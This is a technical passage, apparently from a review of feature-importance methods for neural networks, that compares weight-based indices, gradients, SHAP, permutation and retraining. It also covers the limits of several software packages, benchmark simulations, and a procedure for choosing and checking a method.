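Methods that only change the inputs avoid all of these architectural problems, but they assume that the user knows what counts as an input. A column in a table has the same meaning in every row, whereas a pixel at a given position may show sky in one photograph and a face in the next, and the fifth word of a sentence has no fixed role. A global importance for such a position therefore means little unless the images or texts are aligned. Sawaya similarly notes that the pixels that matter for a classification can differ greatly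 between images.

Even for a single image, the importance scores depend on the choice of unit. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and removing any one usually has little effect on the network's output. Dividing the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels reduces the number of units to 196, but a square may contain half an object and some background. Shapley values for 196 units still involve 2¹⁹⁶ coalitions, which is too many to evaluate, so the values have to be estimated from a sample. Larger regions are quicker to test, but their scores are less specific. In text, the network works on tokens, but removing one token from a longer word may leave a fragment that readers would not recognise. Whole words are more natural units, though the effect of "not" in "not bad" depends on both words.

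The user also has to decide what to put in place of a removed unit. In a convolutional network, the replacement can create a pattern that was not in the original input. With the filter (1, −1) from above and three inputs, the output is ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3). For the uniform input (5, 5, 5), the output is 0. Setting the middle value to zero gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5, because the filter responds to the edge that the removal created. Replacing the middle value with the average of its neighbours leaves the output at 0, so the measured effect of removing x2 depends on the replacement.

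In text, a user can delete a word or replace it with a blank or a mask. Deletion shifts every later word to a new position, which can affect a transformer's output. A mask keeps the positions, but the network may not have seen it in training. If the user blocks attention to a word instead, the remaining attention weights grow so that they still add up to 1. In the two-number example at (2, 0), blocking the first position would raise the weight of the second from 0.12 to 1.

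Some networks have a built-in way to handle missing values. TabOmics accepts a marker for missing data, and its training tables had up to about 10% of their values missing at random. An example with one input marked as missing therefore resembles its training data. But a Shapley calculation also uses coalitions in which at least half the inputs are missing, and the training data hardly ever included such cases.

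The table below assumes that the user has settled these questions, and it ignores how much computation each method needs. "With changes" means the user has to rewrite part of the network, choose an output or add a rule. "Undefined" means the network has no fixed weights from which to compute a score for each input of the dataset.

| Element | Weight-based indices | Slopes and integrated gradients | Relevance propagation | Changing inputs | Retraining |
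|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | with changes | works | works | works | works |
| Gates | undefined | works | with changes | works | works |
| Several outputs | with changes | with changes | with changes | works | works |
| Convolution | with changes, but most inputs tie | works | works | works | works |
| Recurrence without gates | with changes | works | works | works | works |
| Batch normalisation | with changes | works | with changes | works | works |
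| Layer normalisation | undefined | works | with changes | works | works |
| Skip connections | with changes | works | with changes | works | works |
| Embeddings | with changes, but inputs may tie | with changes | with changes | works | works |
| Attention | undefined | works | with changes | works | works |
| Training data as input (TabPFN) | undefined | works | with changes | works | works, by running the network again |

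## What the software supports and what access it needs

Using any of these methods also requires a program that can read the trained network. Most packages support fewer kinds of network than the methods they implement can handle. On an unsupported network, some packages stop with an error and others return wrong scores.

### Packages for R

NeuralNetTools reads networks from the R packages nnet, neuralnet, RSNNS and caret. Users can supply the weights of other networks as a list of numbers. According to NeuralNetTools' *Overview*, the `garson` function handles only networks with one hidden layer and one output, while `olden` handles multiple hidden layers and outputs.

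If a network has connections that skip the hidden layer, `garson` deletes them before calculating importance. Beck warns in *Package 'NeuralNetTools'* that this can produce misleading results. For example, suppose y = 5x1 + ReLU(x2), where x1 reaches the output only through a skip connection. With that connection deleted, `garson` assigns 0% of the importance to x1 and 100% to x2, although the output is five times as sensitive to x1.

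Researchers do not always observe these limits in published work. Pizarroso and colleagues ran `garson` on their iris network, which has three outputs, and interpreted the scores as describing the first species, setosa. The unweighted formula in NeuralNetTools does not use the output weights, so its scores can't be specific to one species.

Lek's profile method needs only a model's predictions, so it could work for any R model with a `predict` function, but the package's version is more limited. Beck notes that networks from neuralnet have no such function. The package therefore rebuilds them with nnet, which works only if they have one hidden layer.

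Beck's CRAN page *NeuralNetTools* (2022) dates version 1.5.3 of the package to January 2022, and this was still the latest version in July 2026. Five other R packages, including NeuralSens, depend on NeuralNetTools.

NeuralSens reads networks from more packages. Version 1.1.3, which Pizarroso and colleagues released in May 2024, has methods for these classes of model:

| R package | Model class |
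|---|---|
| neuralnet | `nn` |
| nnet | `nnet` |
| RSNNS | `mlp` |
| h2o | `H2ORegressionModel`, `H2OMultinomialModel` |
| neural | `list` |
| forecast | `nnetar` |
| caret | `train`, if the model inside comes from a supported package |

All of these are MLPs. The article on the first version mentioned recurrent networks as a possible addition, but version 1.1.3 has no method for them. It did add second derivatives, which help find interactions, and a significance test that works only for caret models.

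For any other MLP, the user has to supply three things:

- the weights and biases, as one list that runs from the first hidden layer to the output
- the number of units in each layer, such as 3, 16, 8 and 1
- the activation function of each layer

NeuralSens has seven built-in activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and softmax, and assumes that all units in a layer use the same one. A user can avoid this restriction by writing a custom function that treats the units differently, but must also write its derivative as a square matrix.

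Pizarroso and colleagues show what this involves for two packages. For monmlp, they had to convert the derivatives into matrices and rescale the data as monmlp does during training. For a network built with Keras, they had to rearrange the weights so that each unit's bias came directly before its weights. A list in the wrong order would still have the right length, so checking the length would not catch the mistake. Both conversions worked. On the simulated data where the true slope for X2 is −0.5, the mean slopes were −0.48 and −0.51. But the list cannot represent a gate, an attention layer or a skip connection.

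### H2O's built-in scores

H2O computes importance scores by default. Its documentation, *Deep Learning (Neural Networks)*, names Gedeon's method but doesn't specify which weights the program uses. A developer told b.benjam... in 2016 that it used only the weights from the first two layers.

This matters even at H2O's default settings, which create two hidden layers of 200 units each. The first two layers of weights then connect the inputs to the first hidden layer and the first hidden layer to the second. The importance calculation doesn't use the weights into the output, so setting half of them to zero would change the predictions but not the importances. The code may have changed since 2016.

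H2O also scores each input unit instead of each table column. By default it turns a categorical column into one yes-or-no input per category, so a column with 70,000 postcodes gets about 70,000 scores, which the user has to combine. The developer said that importance scores are more often a warning that something is wrong than a way to learn what matters.

MLPs are the only neural networks that H2O supports natively. NeuralSens can read H2O's models, so users can compute slopes for them instead of relying on the built-in scores. The example in the NeuralSens manual turns on an H2O option that exports the weights. This option is off by default, so it is best to turn it on before training.

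### Tools that follow the layers

DeepExplainer, part of the SHAP software, estimates Shapley values with a version of DeepLIFT that averages over many baselines. It accepts networks from TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries for building neural networks. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 baselines. Computing time is proportional to the number of baselines, and the random error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as long and cuts the error to about a third.

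The documentation does not list unsupported layers, but such programs fail on nonlinear operations they do not recognise. They run ordinary backpropagation, replacing the slope of each nonlinear operation they recognise with DeepLIFT's multiplier. Tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* explains that most PyTorch implementations keep a list of these operations. An operation missing from the list keeps its ordinary slope.

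In the earlier saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 1. If the program does not recognise the ReLU, it uses the ReLU's ordinary slope, which is 0 at this input, and gives x a score of 0.

Whether this happens can depend on how the programmer wrote the network. In PyTorch, a ReLU can be a *module*, an object that represents a layer, or a plain function call. The developer gabrieltseng, who proposed a PyTorch version of DeepExplainer, explained that it works backwards through the modules because PyTorch no longer gives access to the stored inputs of many functions. A ReLU written as a function call has no module of its own, so two programs that make identical predictions can get different scores. Captum and Zennit, two other PyTorch libraries, also attach their DeepLIFT and LRP rules to modules.

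Users have run into such problems with common networks. In the forum thread *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reports warnings that DeepExplainer did not recognise two modules, followed by errors. One module, Flatten, only rearranges numbers, so its ordinary slope is correct. The other, AdaptiveMaxPool2d, returns the largest value in each region of an image, and its ordinary slope can give wrong scores. For example, if a unit returns the larger of x1 and x2, the baseline is (0, 1) and the input is (2, 1), the output rises by 1, from 1 to 2. But multiplying the slope for x1, which is 1, by the rise in x1, which is 2, gives x1 a score of 2 instead of 1.

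According to *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, another user could not run DeepExplainer on the image network ResNet50 because an operation overwrites its own input in memory. The user says the same problem had previously produced only a warning.

By default, DeepExplainer checks whether the scores add up to the difference in output, which would catch both of the wrong scores above. Setting `check_additivity=False` turns off the check and its error message but leaves the scores wrong. Adding every activation function to the list would not be enough for a transformer, because attention and layer normalisation need rules of their own, as Ali and colleagues showed for LRP.

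Kundaje Lab tested its original DeepLIFT program with TensorFlow 1.7, released in 2018. The program can convert networks built with Keras, but users of other libraries have to rebuild their networks from DeepLIFT's own layers.

Permutation importance and KernelSHAP avoid all of these problems because they need only a function that takes inputs and returns predictions. KernelSHAP samples subsets of the inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The online textbook chapter *Deep Model Explainability* calls this computation prohibitive for images with hundreds of thousands of pixels or texts with thousands of tokens.

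### Speed and range

Pizarroso and colleagues compared the speed of several R functions on YearPredictionMSD, a dataset with 90 inputs and 515,345 rows. They used networks with one output and one hidden layer of 10, 30, 50 or 100 units. They varied the number of inputs from 5 to 90 and the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000. The table lists each function's speed rank and the range of networks it covers.

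| Function | Speed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| `garson` | fastest | MLPs with one hidden layer and one output |
| `olden` | fastest | MLPs with any number of hidden layers |
| `SensAnalysisMLP` (NeuralSens) | middle | MLPs with any number of hidden layers and outputs |
| `lekprofile` | middle | networks from four R packages, though the method suits any model |
| `partial`, with all ICE curves | slowest | any model that makes predictions |

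The fastest functions support the fewest types of network because they only combine the network's weights and never run it. Their speed therefore does not depend on the number of samples, but the weights must be in the simple arrangement of an MLP. `partial` does not require this arrangement, but it has to draw a curve for every input at every data point, which means 900,000 curves for 90 inputs and 10,000 samples.

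The two functions in the middle slow down for different reasons. `lekprofile` draws a fixed number of curves per input, so its time depends mainly on the number of inputs. `SensAnalysisMLP` takes longer with more samples and more hidden units. It stores the slopes of each layer as a square matrix, which has 100 entries for 10 units and 10,000 for 100 units. But it returns the slopes for all outputs at once, while the other functions need a separate call for each output, so with ten outputs they would take roughly ten times as long.

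The comparison did not include permutation importance, KernelSHAP or automatic differentiation. Automatic differentiation computes the same slopes as NeuralSens but is not limited to MLPs, so a fast method does not have to be restricted to a narrow range of networks.

### Four levels of access

Many users don't control the model, so which of these tools they can use depends on what its owner lets them see. The access listed in each row of the table also allows the methods in the rows below it.

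| Access | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Weights and design of the network | Garson's and Olden's indices, LRP, DeepLIFT, LazyVI |
| Gradients for chosen inputs | slopes, gradient × input, integrated gradients |
| Scores or probabilities for chosen inputs | small noise, partial dependence, approximate slopes |
| Final answers only | permutation importance, and rougher versions of LIME and KernelSHAP |

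Someone with the weights and the design can rebuild the network and run any method on it. Someone with the weights but not the activation functions can compute only the weight-based indices. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret could still compute gradients for an outside auditor. The auditor could then use integrated gradients, but not LRP or DeepLIFT, which need the values inside the network.

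A company that sells predictions through an interface normally doesn't provide the model's weights or gradients. Its customers can only change the inputs and observe the result, and they pay for every query. At one cent per query, shuffling 20 inputs once over 1,000 data points would cost $210, including the predictions on the unshuffled data. Customers usually can't retrain the model without an input, though a hosted version of TabPFN would be an exception because the user supplies the training rows.

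Final answers contain less information than probabilities. Suppose the owner of the example network reports "yes" when y is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, without giving y itself. The answers for A, B, C and D are then no, yes, no and no. Raising or lowering any input by 0.1 changes none of these answers, so small noise and approximate slopes both give all three inputs an importance of zero.

Shuffling still ranks the inputs in the same order as it does with the full outputs. Of the 12 possible replacements for each input, one changes the answer for x1, five do for x2, and none do for x3, giving error rates of 8%, 42% and 0%. On larger datasets, an input that shifts many outputs without moving them across the threshold would go undetected.

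If a model's answers are partly random, as language models' answers often are, a user can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. When the true probability is 50%, 100 repetitions give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Measuring the effect of removing one word requires comparing two such estimates, and the standard error of their difference is about 7 points. Halving that error takes four times as many queries.

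## Tests against known importance

A method can be fast and easy to apply but still rank the inputs wrongly. To check a ranking, researchers need data for which they know the correct one. On real data, they can only check whether the methods agree, so they usually create synthetic data. They choose a formula, generate inputs and outcomes from it, train a network on these data and compare each method's scores with the formula.

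### Trout, simulations and a reversal

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) is the best-known early comparison. It applied seven methods to a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from features of the habitat. Partial derivatives ranked first because they gave the most complete results, followed by Lek's profiles. Adding noise and Garson's index came next, since both sorted the inputs well but lacked stability. Then came two shortcuts for stepwise selection, one that deletes an input's weights from the trained network and one that fixes the input at its mean, which gave identical results. Ordinary stepwise selection came last. The ranking reflects how informative and stable the methods were. The study could not measure their accuracy because nobody knew which habitat features really mattered to the trout.

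Olden and colleagues raised this objection a year later and repeated the comparison on simulated data, measuring how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. The connection-weight index reached an average similarity of 0.92. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, including partial derivatives, which had performed best in the 2003 comparison. Garson's index scored lowest. Only the connection-weight index consistently ranked every input correctly, while the others identified the first few important inputs or none at all.

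The strength of this evidence depends on the shape of the simulated relationships, which the abstract describes only as "defined". If they were linear, the test favoured the connection-weight index. A network fitted to a linear relationship can keep its hidden units on the nearly straight part of their S-shaped curves, where their slopes hardly vary, so an index that ignores activation functions loses little accuracy.

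*An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen, 2007) later proposed randomising one input at a time, a method that only queries the model. According to *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (de Oña and Garrido, 2014), this method performed as well as the connection-weight index on complex ecological systems.

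Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion from Olden and colleagues. He argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological faults and ran a simulation designed to avoid them. Garson's index did better than the connection-weight index in every sample he simulated.

Two small networks show how both results could be right. First, add a bias of 10 to both hidden units of the example network, so that both are active at all four data points. The output is then 2x2, as Olden's index implies, but Garson's index still ranks x1 first. The second network is

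y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + 0.5·ReLU(x2) − 0.5·ReLU(−x2)

The first two terms add up to the absolute value of x1 and the last two to 0.5x2. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error by 0.73 and shuffling x2 raises it by 0.5. Olden's index reverses this order, giving x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. The weighted form of Garson's index gets the order right, with 67% for x1 and 33% for x2. The unweighted form gives a tie.

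Olden's index tends to do better in simulations with mostly linear effects, while Garson's can do better when the effects are strongly curved and symmetric. Doing better in either kind of simulation doesn't justify using an index on data where the shape of the effects is unknown.

Some comparisons cannot separate the methods at all. Ibrahim compared seven in 2013, and csiu (2017), in *Day32*, a blog post, recalculated four of them from the published weights of a network with three inputs and four hidden units:

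| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olden's index, as a share of the total | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| Olden's index times each input's partial correlation | 6% | 76% | 18% |
| Squared change of the first-layer weights during training | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| Garson's index | 18% | 57% | 25% |

All four methods rank x2 first, x3 second and x1 last. This agreement is expected because the product of the weights is positive along every path in this network, so nothing cancels and the ranking doesn't depend on whether a method keeps the signs. csiu could not reproduce the partial-derivative scores because Ibrahim's paper lacked the necessary details. The two remaining methods fit linear regressions to the data and don't use the network.

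De Oña and Garrido found that importance scores can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random starting weights, which is another reason to distrust comparisons that use a single network. They trained 50 such networks on 858 surveys in which bus passengers in Granada rated 12 aspects of the service. With partial derivatives or Olden's index, an aspect could get almost any relative importance between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. Scores from Lek's profiles and added noise varied less. The frequency of buses, for example, always scored above 70% with Lek's profiles and above 55% with added noise. Averaging over the 50 networks made the four methods' rankings similar, but this doesn't show that the rankings are correct.

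### Sixteen measures and weight decay

A ranking can also be judged by its usefulness. In 2000, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa, in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, tested 16 measures on seven classification problems, including heart disease, diabetes and credit approval. They scaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and added one useless random input to each problem. For each measure, they then did the following:

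1. Train ten networks from different starting weights and average each input's score over them.
2. Remove the input with the lowest score, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. After each removal, train at least ten new networks on the remaining inputs and record their average accuracy on test data.
4. Keep the set of inputs with the highest accuracy. If two sets are statistically indistinguishable, keep the smaller one.

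The best measure overall fixes an input at a constant value and records how much the network's performance drops. Measures that use the size of individual weights came second and third. The five measures based on derivatives finished between joint fifth and joint tenth. But the measure in last place also fixes inputs at a constant value, so the basic idea behind a measure did not determine how well it worked. The top-ranked measure was also not the best on every problem. On heart disease, it led to 76% accuracy with five inputs, while one derivative measure reached 82.9% with the same number.

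The main purpose of the study was to test weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Other researchers had recommended it because it should shrink the weights of irrelevant inputs. It turned out to be no general improvement:

| Measure (overall place without weight decay) | Problems where weight decay helped | No difference | Problems where it hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed input, best version (1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
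| Size of weights, Tetko's version (2) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Size of weights, Belue's version (3) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Fixed input, Mao's version (joint 5) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Variance of an input's weights, El-Deredy's version (15) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed input, Lee's version (16) | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa conclude that weight decay helps the worst measures but harms the best, and that it should be avoided when measuring input importance. However, the lowest-ranked measure got worse with weight decay on four of the seven problems.

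Weight decay also made the measures more alike. With weight decay, eight of the 16 measures led to the same result on heart disease, an accuracy of 79.1% using eight inputs. Without it, those eight measures led to five different results. A likely reason is that small weights keep the hidden units on the nearly straight part of their curves, where weights and derivatives contain much the same information.

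This kind of test rewards measures that find a small, sufficient set of inputs, rather than those that best describe the trained network. Suppose a network relies equally on two copies of an informative input. If a measure correctly gives both copies high scores, both will stay until late in the process, although a new network would need only one. A measure that wrongly gave one copy a low score would do better in the test, because that copy would be removed early. Only the random input had a known importance, but the published tables do not show where each measure ranked it.

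### Curved relationships and irrelevant inputs

Simulations can make the task harder by combining curved relationships with many irrelevant inputs. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?*, did this for 20 methods. Each of their first four datasets has 1,000 data points, two classes and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

- In RING, a point belongs to the positive class if its first two inputs place it inside a ring-shaped band.
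- In XOR, it is positive if one of the two inputs is above 0.5 and the other is below.
- RING+XOR uses four inputs and counts a point as positive if it meets either condition.
- RING+XOR+SUM adds a third way to be positive, a large sum of two further inputs plus some noise.

The researchers then added irrelevant inputs to bring the total to 2,048. The standard network was an MLP with two hidden layers of 16 units. The main score is the share of the p relevant inputs that a method places in its top p, averaged over all the dataset sizes. A fifth dataset, DAG, comes from a simulated system of causes and effects in which seven inputs influence the outcome.

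The table gives this score, in percent, for some of the methods. The first row, calculated here for comparison, is the average score a random ranking would get. It is well above zero because the smallest datasets contain only relevant inputs.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM | DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 | |
| Plain gradients | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 | 56.1 | 14.3 |
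| Integrated gradients | 24.2 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 14.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 24.2 | 53.0 | 34.6 | 55.3 | 14.3 |
| Permutation | 25.8 | 53.0 | 32.9 | 55.6 | 16.7 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 23.5 | 52.3 | 35.4 | 55.3 | 16.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 | 14.3 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 | 16.7 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 | 21.4 |

LassoNet is a network that selects inputs while it trains. mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance) ranks inputs by their statistical association with the outcome, without using a predictive model.

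Methods that explain an already trained network score about the same in these tests. The ten that Passemiers and colleagues tested scored between 23.5% and 26.5% on RING and between 52.3% and 54.5% on XOR. It made almost no difference whether a method needed the network's internals or only queried it. All ten explained networks of the same design, and those networks had often learned little. On RING, the networks' predictions were close to guessing once there were more than 32 inputs.

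The low scores therefore don't show that the methods misdescribed the networks. If a network has fitted chance patterns in irrelevant inputs, a faithful method should show that the network relies on them. Passemiers and colleagues similarly call the selection of inputs a chicken-and-egg problem, because good scores require a good network, and a good network is easier to train for someone who already knows which inputs matter. The low scores are still a serious failure for anyone who wants to learn about the data, and changing the explanation method would not have fixed them.

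The random forest did well on RING because each relevant input is informative by itself. In XOR, knowing one input leaves the chance of a positive outcome at 50%, so a decision tree gains nothing from its first split and may choose an irrelevant input. mRMR has the same weakness and scored below the random ranking on XOR. A network can learn from the two inputs together, which probably explains why LassoNet did best on XOR.

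The paper's conclusion also claims that Relief, an older method that compares neighbouring data points, outperformed the network-based methods on every dataset except XOR, but the results don't support this. On RING+XOR+SUM, Relief scored 43.9%, while the ten methods that explain a trained network scored 55% to 56%.

On DAG, most of those ten methods found about one of the seven causes. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, did best, finding two (28.6%). Another 74 inputs were correlated with the outcome without causing it, and none of the methods was noticeably good at telling them apart from the causes.

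*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) also uses this kind of test. It evaluates a layer that assigns a weight to each input of a network, and checks the weights on XOR and SynthA, two artificial datasets with known relevant inputs. It also uses cancer and spam data, where the relevant inputs are not known in advance. Both the 2023 and the 2026 tests use tables of numbers, whereas the comparisons of relevance rules for transformers and large image networks relied mainly on removal tests.

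### Do large weights mark the important parts?

Garson's index and the simpler sums of weights assume that larger weights mean more influence. Two recent studies tested a related assumption for hidden units and individual weights rather than inputs, so their results are only indirect evidence about these indices.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained MLPs to recognise handwritten digits. They used Shapley values to estimate each hidden unit's contribution to accuracy, switching off many combinations of units. They then compared each unit's contribution with the average absolute value of its incoming and outgoing weights.

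The correlation depended on the size of the network and how it was trained. Without a penalty on large weights, the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 hidden units, which was just enough for the task, and rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially one on the absolute size of the weights, it was high at every network size.

A second experiment suggests why. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 units that contributed most from networks with 200 hidden units. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing in the networks trained with a penalty, but only to 50% in those trained without one. Removing the other 160 units did not reduce accuracy in the networks trained with a penalty. The penalty had concentrated the computation in a few units with large weights, while the networks trained without it had spread the computation across more units.

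In Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa's experiments, weight decay hurt Belue's weight-size measure of input importance on four of seven problems and helped it on two. The finding that weight-based indices for units work better after training with a penalty therefore can't be assumed to hold for inputs. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different penalties, tasks and definitions of importance.

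In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set single weights to zero, one at a time, in three image networks, the small LeNet-5 and the deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They ranked the weights by how much accuracy the network lost and compared this ranking with a ranking by size. At most about 25% of the weights in the largest tenth were also in the most important tenth. The overlap would be 10% if the rankings were unrelated, so a weight's size gave some information about its importance but predicted it poorly.

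That figure is uncertain for the deeper networks. Setting one weight among millions to zero barely changes the accuracy, so the importance ranking is partly noise, which lowers the overlap even if large weights do matter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is most reliable for LeNet-5.

Changing many weights at once gave clearer results. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Multiplying or dividing the weights widened this gap, but these operations change large weights more, which exaggerates their importance.

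The researchers also deleted groups of weights and retrained the rest of the network. The deeper networks recovered from most deletions, but not from the loss of the largest tenth of weights. The lasting damage came mainly from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The abstract reports accuracy 10% to 20% below the original, while the results section describes a fall to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Most large weights were therefore replaceable, even though disturbing all of them at once did great harm. The study gives no margins of error, so its exact numbers are only indicative.

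### When SHAP credits inputs that cannot matter

Methods that only query the model avoid the problem of interpreting weights, but they can make errors that would be obvious from the weights. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) found that, on average, 47% of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer.

The networks are spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing signals at discrete time steps. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, or in some versions just 0 or 1. The networks have one hidden layer and classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, so they have 784 inputs. A pixel whose weights to all the hidden units are zero cannot affect the output, so its importance is known to be zero without any simulated data.

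Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if its SHAP score was further from zero than a chosen threshold. They repeated the calculation with three sample sizes:

| Samples | Mean computing time | Pixels wrongly marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 36.95% |

The 47% figure matches the average of these three rows, so it depends on the sample sizes used. Each tenfold increase in the sample lowered the error by about 10 percentage points. The paper is unclear about what the percentages are shares of. One sentence describes them as a share of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant, while another can be read as describing a share of the unconnected pixels.

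The error comes from estimating Shapley values, not from their definition. Adding an unconnected input to any coalition leaves the output unchanged, so its exact Shapley value is zero. But 784 inputs have 2⁷⁸⁴ coalitions, and even a million samples cover a negligible fraction of them.

A regression on a few coalitions can give an unconnected input a nonzero score. Suppose the output is 1 if x1 and x2 are both present and 0 otherwise, and x3 is unconnected. The exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. KernelSHAP chooses scores that add up to the total change of 1 and whose sum over each sampled coalition is as close as possible to the output for that coalition. Suppose the sample contains only the three pairs. The output is 1 for x1 and x2 together and 0 for the other two pairs, and the best-fitting scores are 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33, so x3 appears to lower the output. Adding the three single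 inputs to the sample restores the exact values.

Other ways of estimating Shapley values don't have this problem. If a program switches inputs on one at a time in random orders, switching on an unconnected input never changes the output, so its score is exactly zero however few orders the program tries. Permutation importance also gives such an input exactly zero. The paper names the SHAP library but not which of its estimators produced the scores. The non-zero scores suggest a regression like KernelSHAP's.

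The result thus shows a problem with one way of sampling when there are many inputs and few samples, not with model-agnostic methods in general. With 20 inputs, a program could evaluate every coalition. The size of the error also depends on the threshold, whose value the paper doesn't give. A higher threshold would exclude pixels with small accidental scores but could also exclude weak real effects.

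In another respect, the test is lenient, because it detects only inputs with no connection at all. A connected input can also be irrelevant if its effects cancel out or never change a unit's signal. The same sampling error could occur in ordinary networks, but nobody could prove it from the weights, which are rarely exactly zero.

Kar and colleagues propose a logical method as an alternative. It searches for a set of pixels that guarantees the network's answer, but would no longer do so if any pixel were removed. Such a set never contains an unconnected pixel. But the method needs the network's weights, and its encoding works because they are restricted to a few whole numbers. For the networks that recognise all ten digits, finding one set took between 16 minutes and an hour on average, and the sets contained 280 to 437 of the 784 pixels.

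## Choosing a method and checking its result

No method came first in every one of these tests, so past results alone can't settle which one to use. The choice depends on the question and the network, and the scores then need checking on that network. One workable procedure is:

1. State which question needs an answer: how fast the output changes with an input, how much of one prediction the input accounts for, how much the trained network's accuracy depends on it, or how much accuracy a new network would lose without it.
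2. List the network's elements, such as gates or attention, and the available access: weights, gradients, scores or only final answers.
3. Strike out the methods that the elements or the access exclude.
4. Run one of the remaining methods that answers the question, and another that works differently.
5. Check the results with as many of the tests below as the access permits.
6. Report the scores along with the formula, the output they describe, the scaling of the inputs, any baseline or replacement values, the data, the number of repetitions, the network's accuracy and any check that failed.

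For step 4, these pairs suit a user with full access:

| Question | Main method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does the output change? | slopes, with their mean and root mean square | ICE curves, which follow the output over longer distances |
| How much of this prediction does the input account for? | integrated gradients | Shapley values with the same baseline |
| How much does the trained network's accuracy depend on it? | permutation importance on test data | root mean square slope times the input's standard deviation |
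| How much accuracy would a new network lose? | leave-one-covariate-out | conditional permutation |

The second method often measures something slightly different, so the two results need not match. Where they differ greatly, the user has reason to look more closely. If gradients are unavailable, Shapley values can become the main method for the second question.

The table omits the weight-based indices because they do not, in general, measure any of the four quantities.

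### The example network's scores side by side

These are the scores of the example network on its four data points:

| Method | What it measures | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garson's index | shares of the absolute weights | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Olden's index | slope if all hidden units were active | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean slope | average slope, with its sign | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Root mean square slope | typical steepness in either direction | 1.41 | 1.22 | 0.71 |
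| Permutation importance | extra error of the trained network | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Retraining | extra error of a new network | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two methods rank x1 first and four rank x2 first. Most of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For x1, the mean slope measures the average direction of the effect and the root mean square measures its typical size, and both are correct.

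The root mean square and permutation importance differ because they assume changes of different sizes. Suppose each input in turn moves up or down by a fixed amount at all four points, with equal chance. The mean squared change in the output is:

| Size of the move | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

x1 leads for moves of up to about 0.58, and x2 leads for larger ones. Someone who wants to know the effect of a small measurement error should therefore worry most about x1, while someone who might lose a whole column of data should worry most about x2.

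The remaining zeros also reflect what each method measures. Permutation gives x3 a score of 0 because x3 never varies in the data, and retraining gives x1 a score of 0 because a new network performs just as well without it.

Garson's index is the exception, because here the method itself is at fault. It gives x3 the same score as x2, which is not a correct answer to any version of the four questions on these data.

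### Training again from different starts

The first check is to train the network several times from different random weights and compare the scores. If the networks predict equally well but their scores vary widely, a ranking from any one of them is unreliable evidence about the data.

Beck tested Olden's index this way, according to Pizarroso and colleagues, who write that the index depends heavily on the network's structure and starting weights. For example, the small networks ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) and ReLU(x1 + 10) − 10 both compute x1, with a slope of 1, as long as x1 stays above −10, but Olden's index is 2 for the first and 1 for the second.

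Pizarroso and colleagues ran a similar test on slopes, using their simulated data, where Y = X1² − 0.5·X2 plus noise. They trained 50 networks with 1 hidden unit, 50 with 10 and 50 with 20, and plotted the average, lowest and highest value of each summary. When the networks had enough hidden units to predict Y precisely, the summaries varied negligibly between networks compared with their values.

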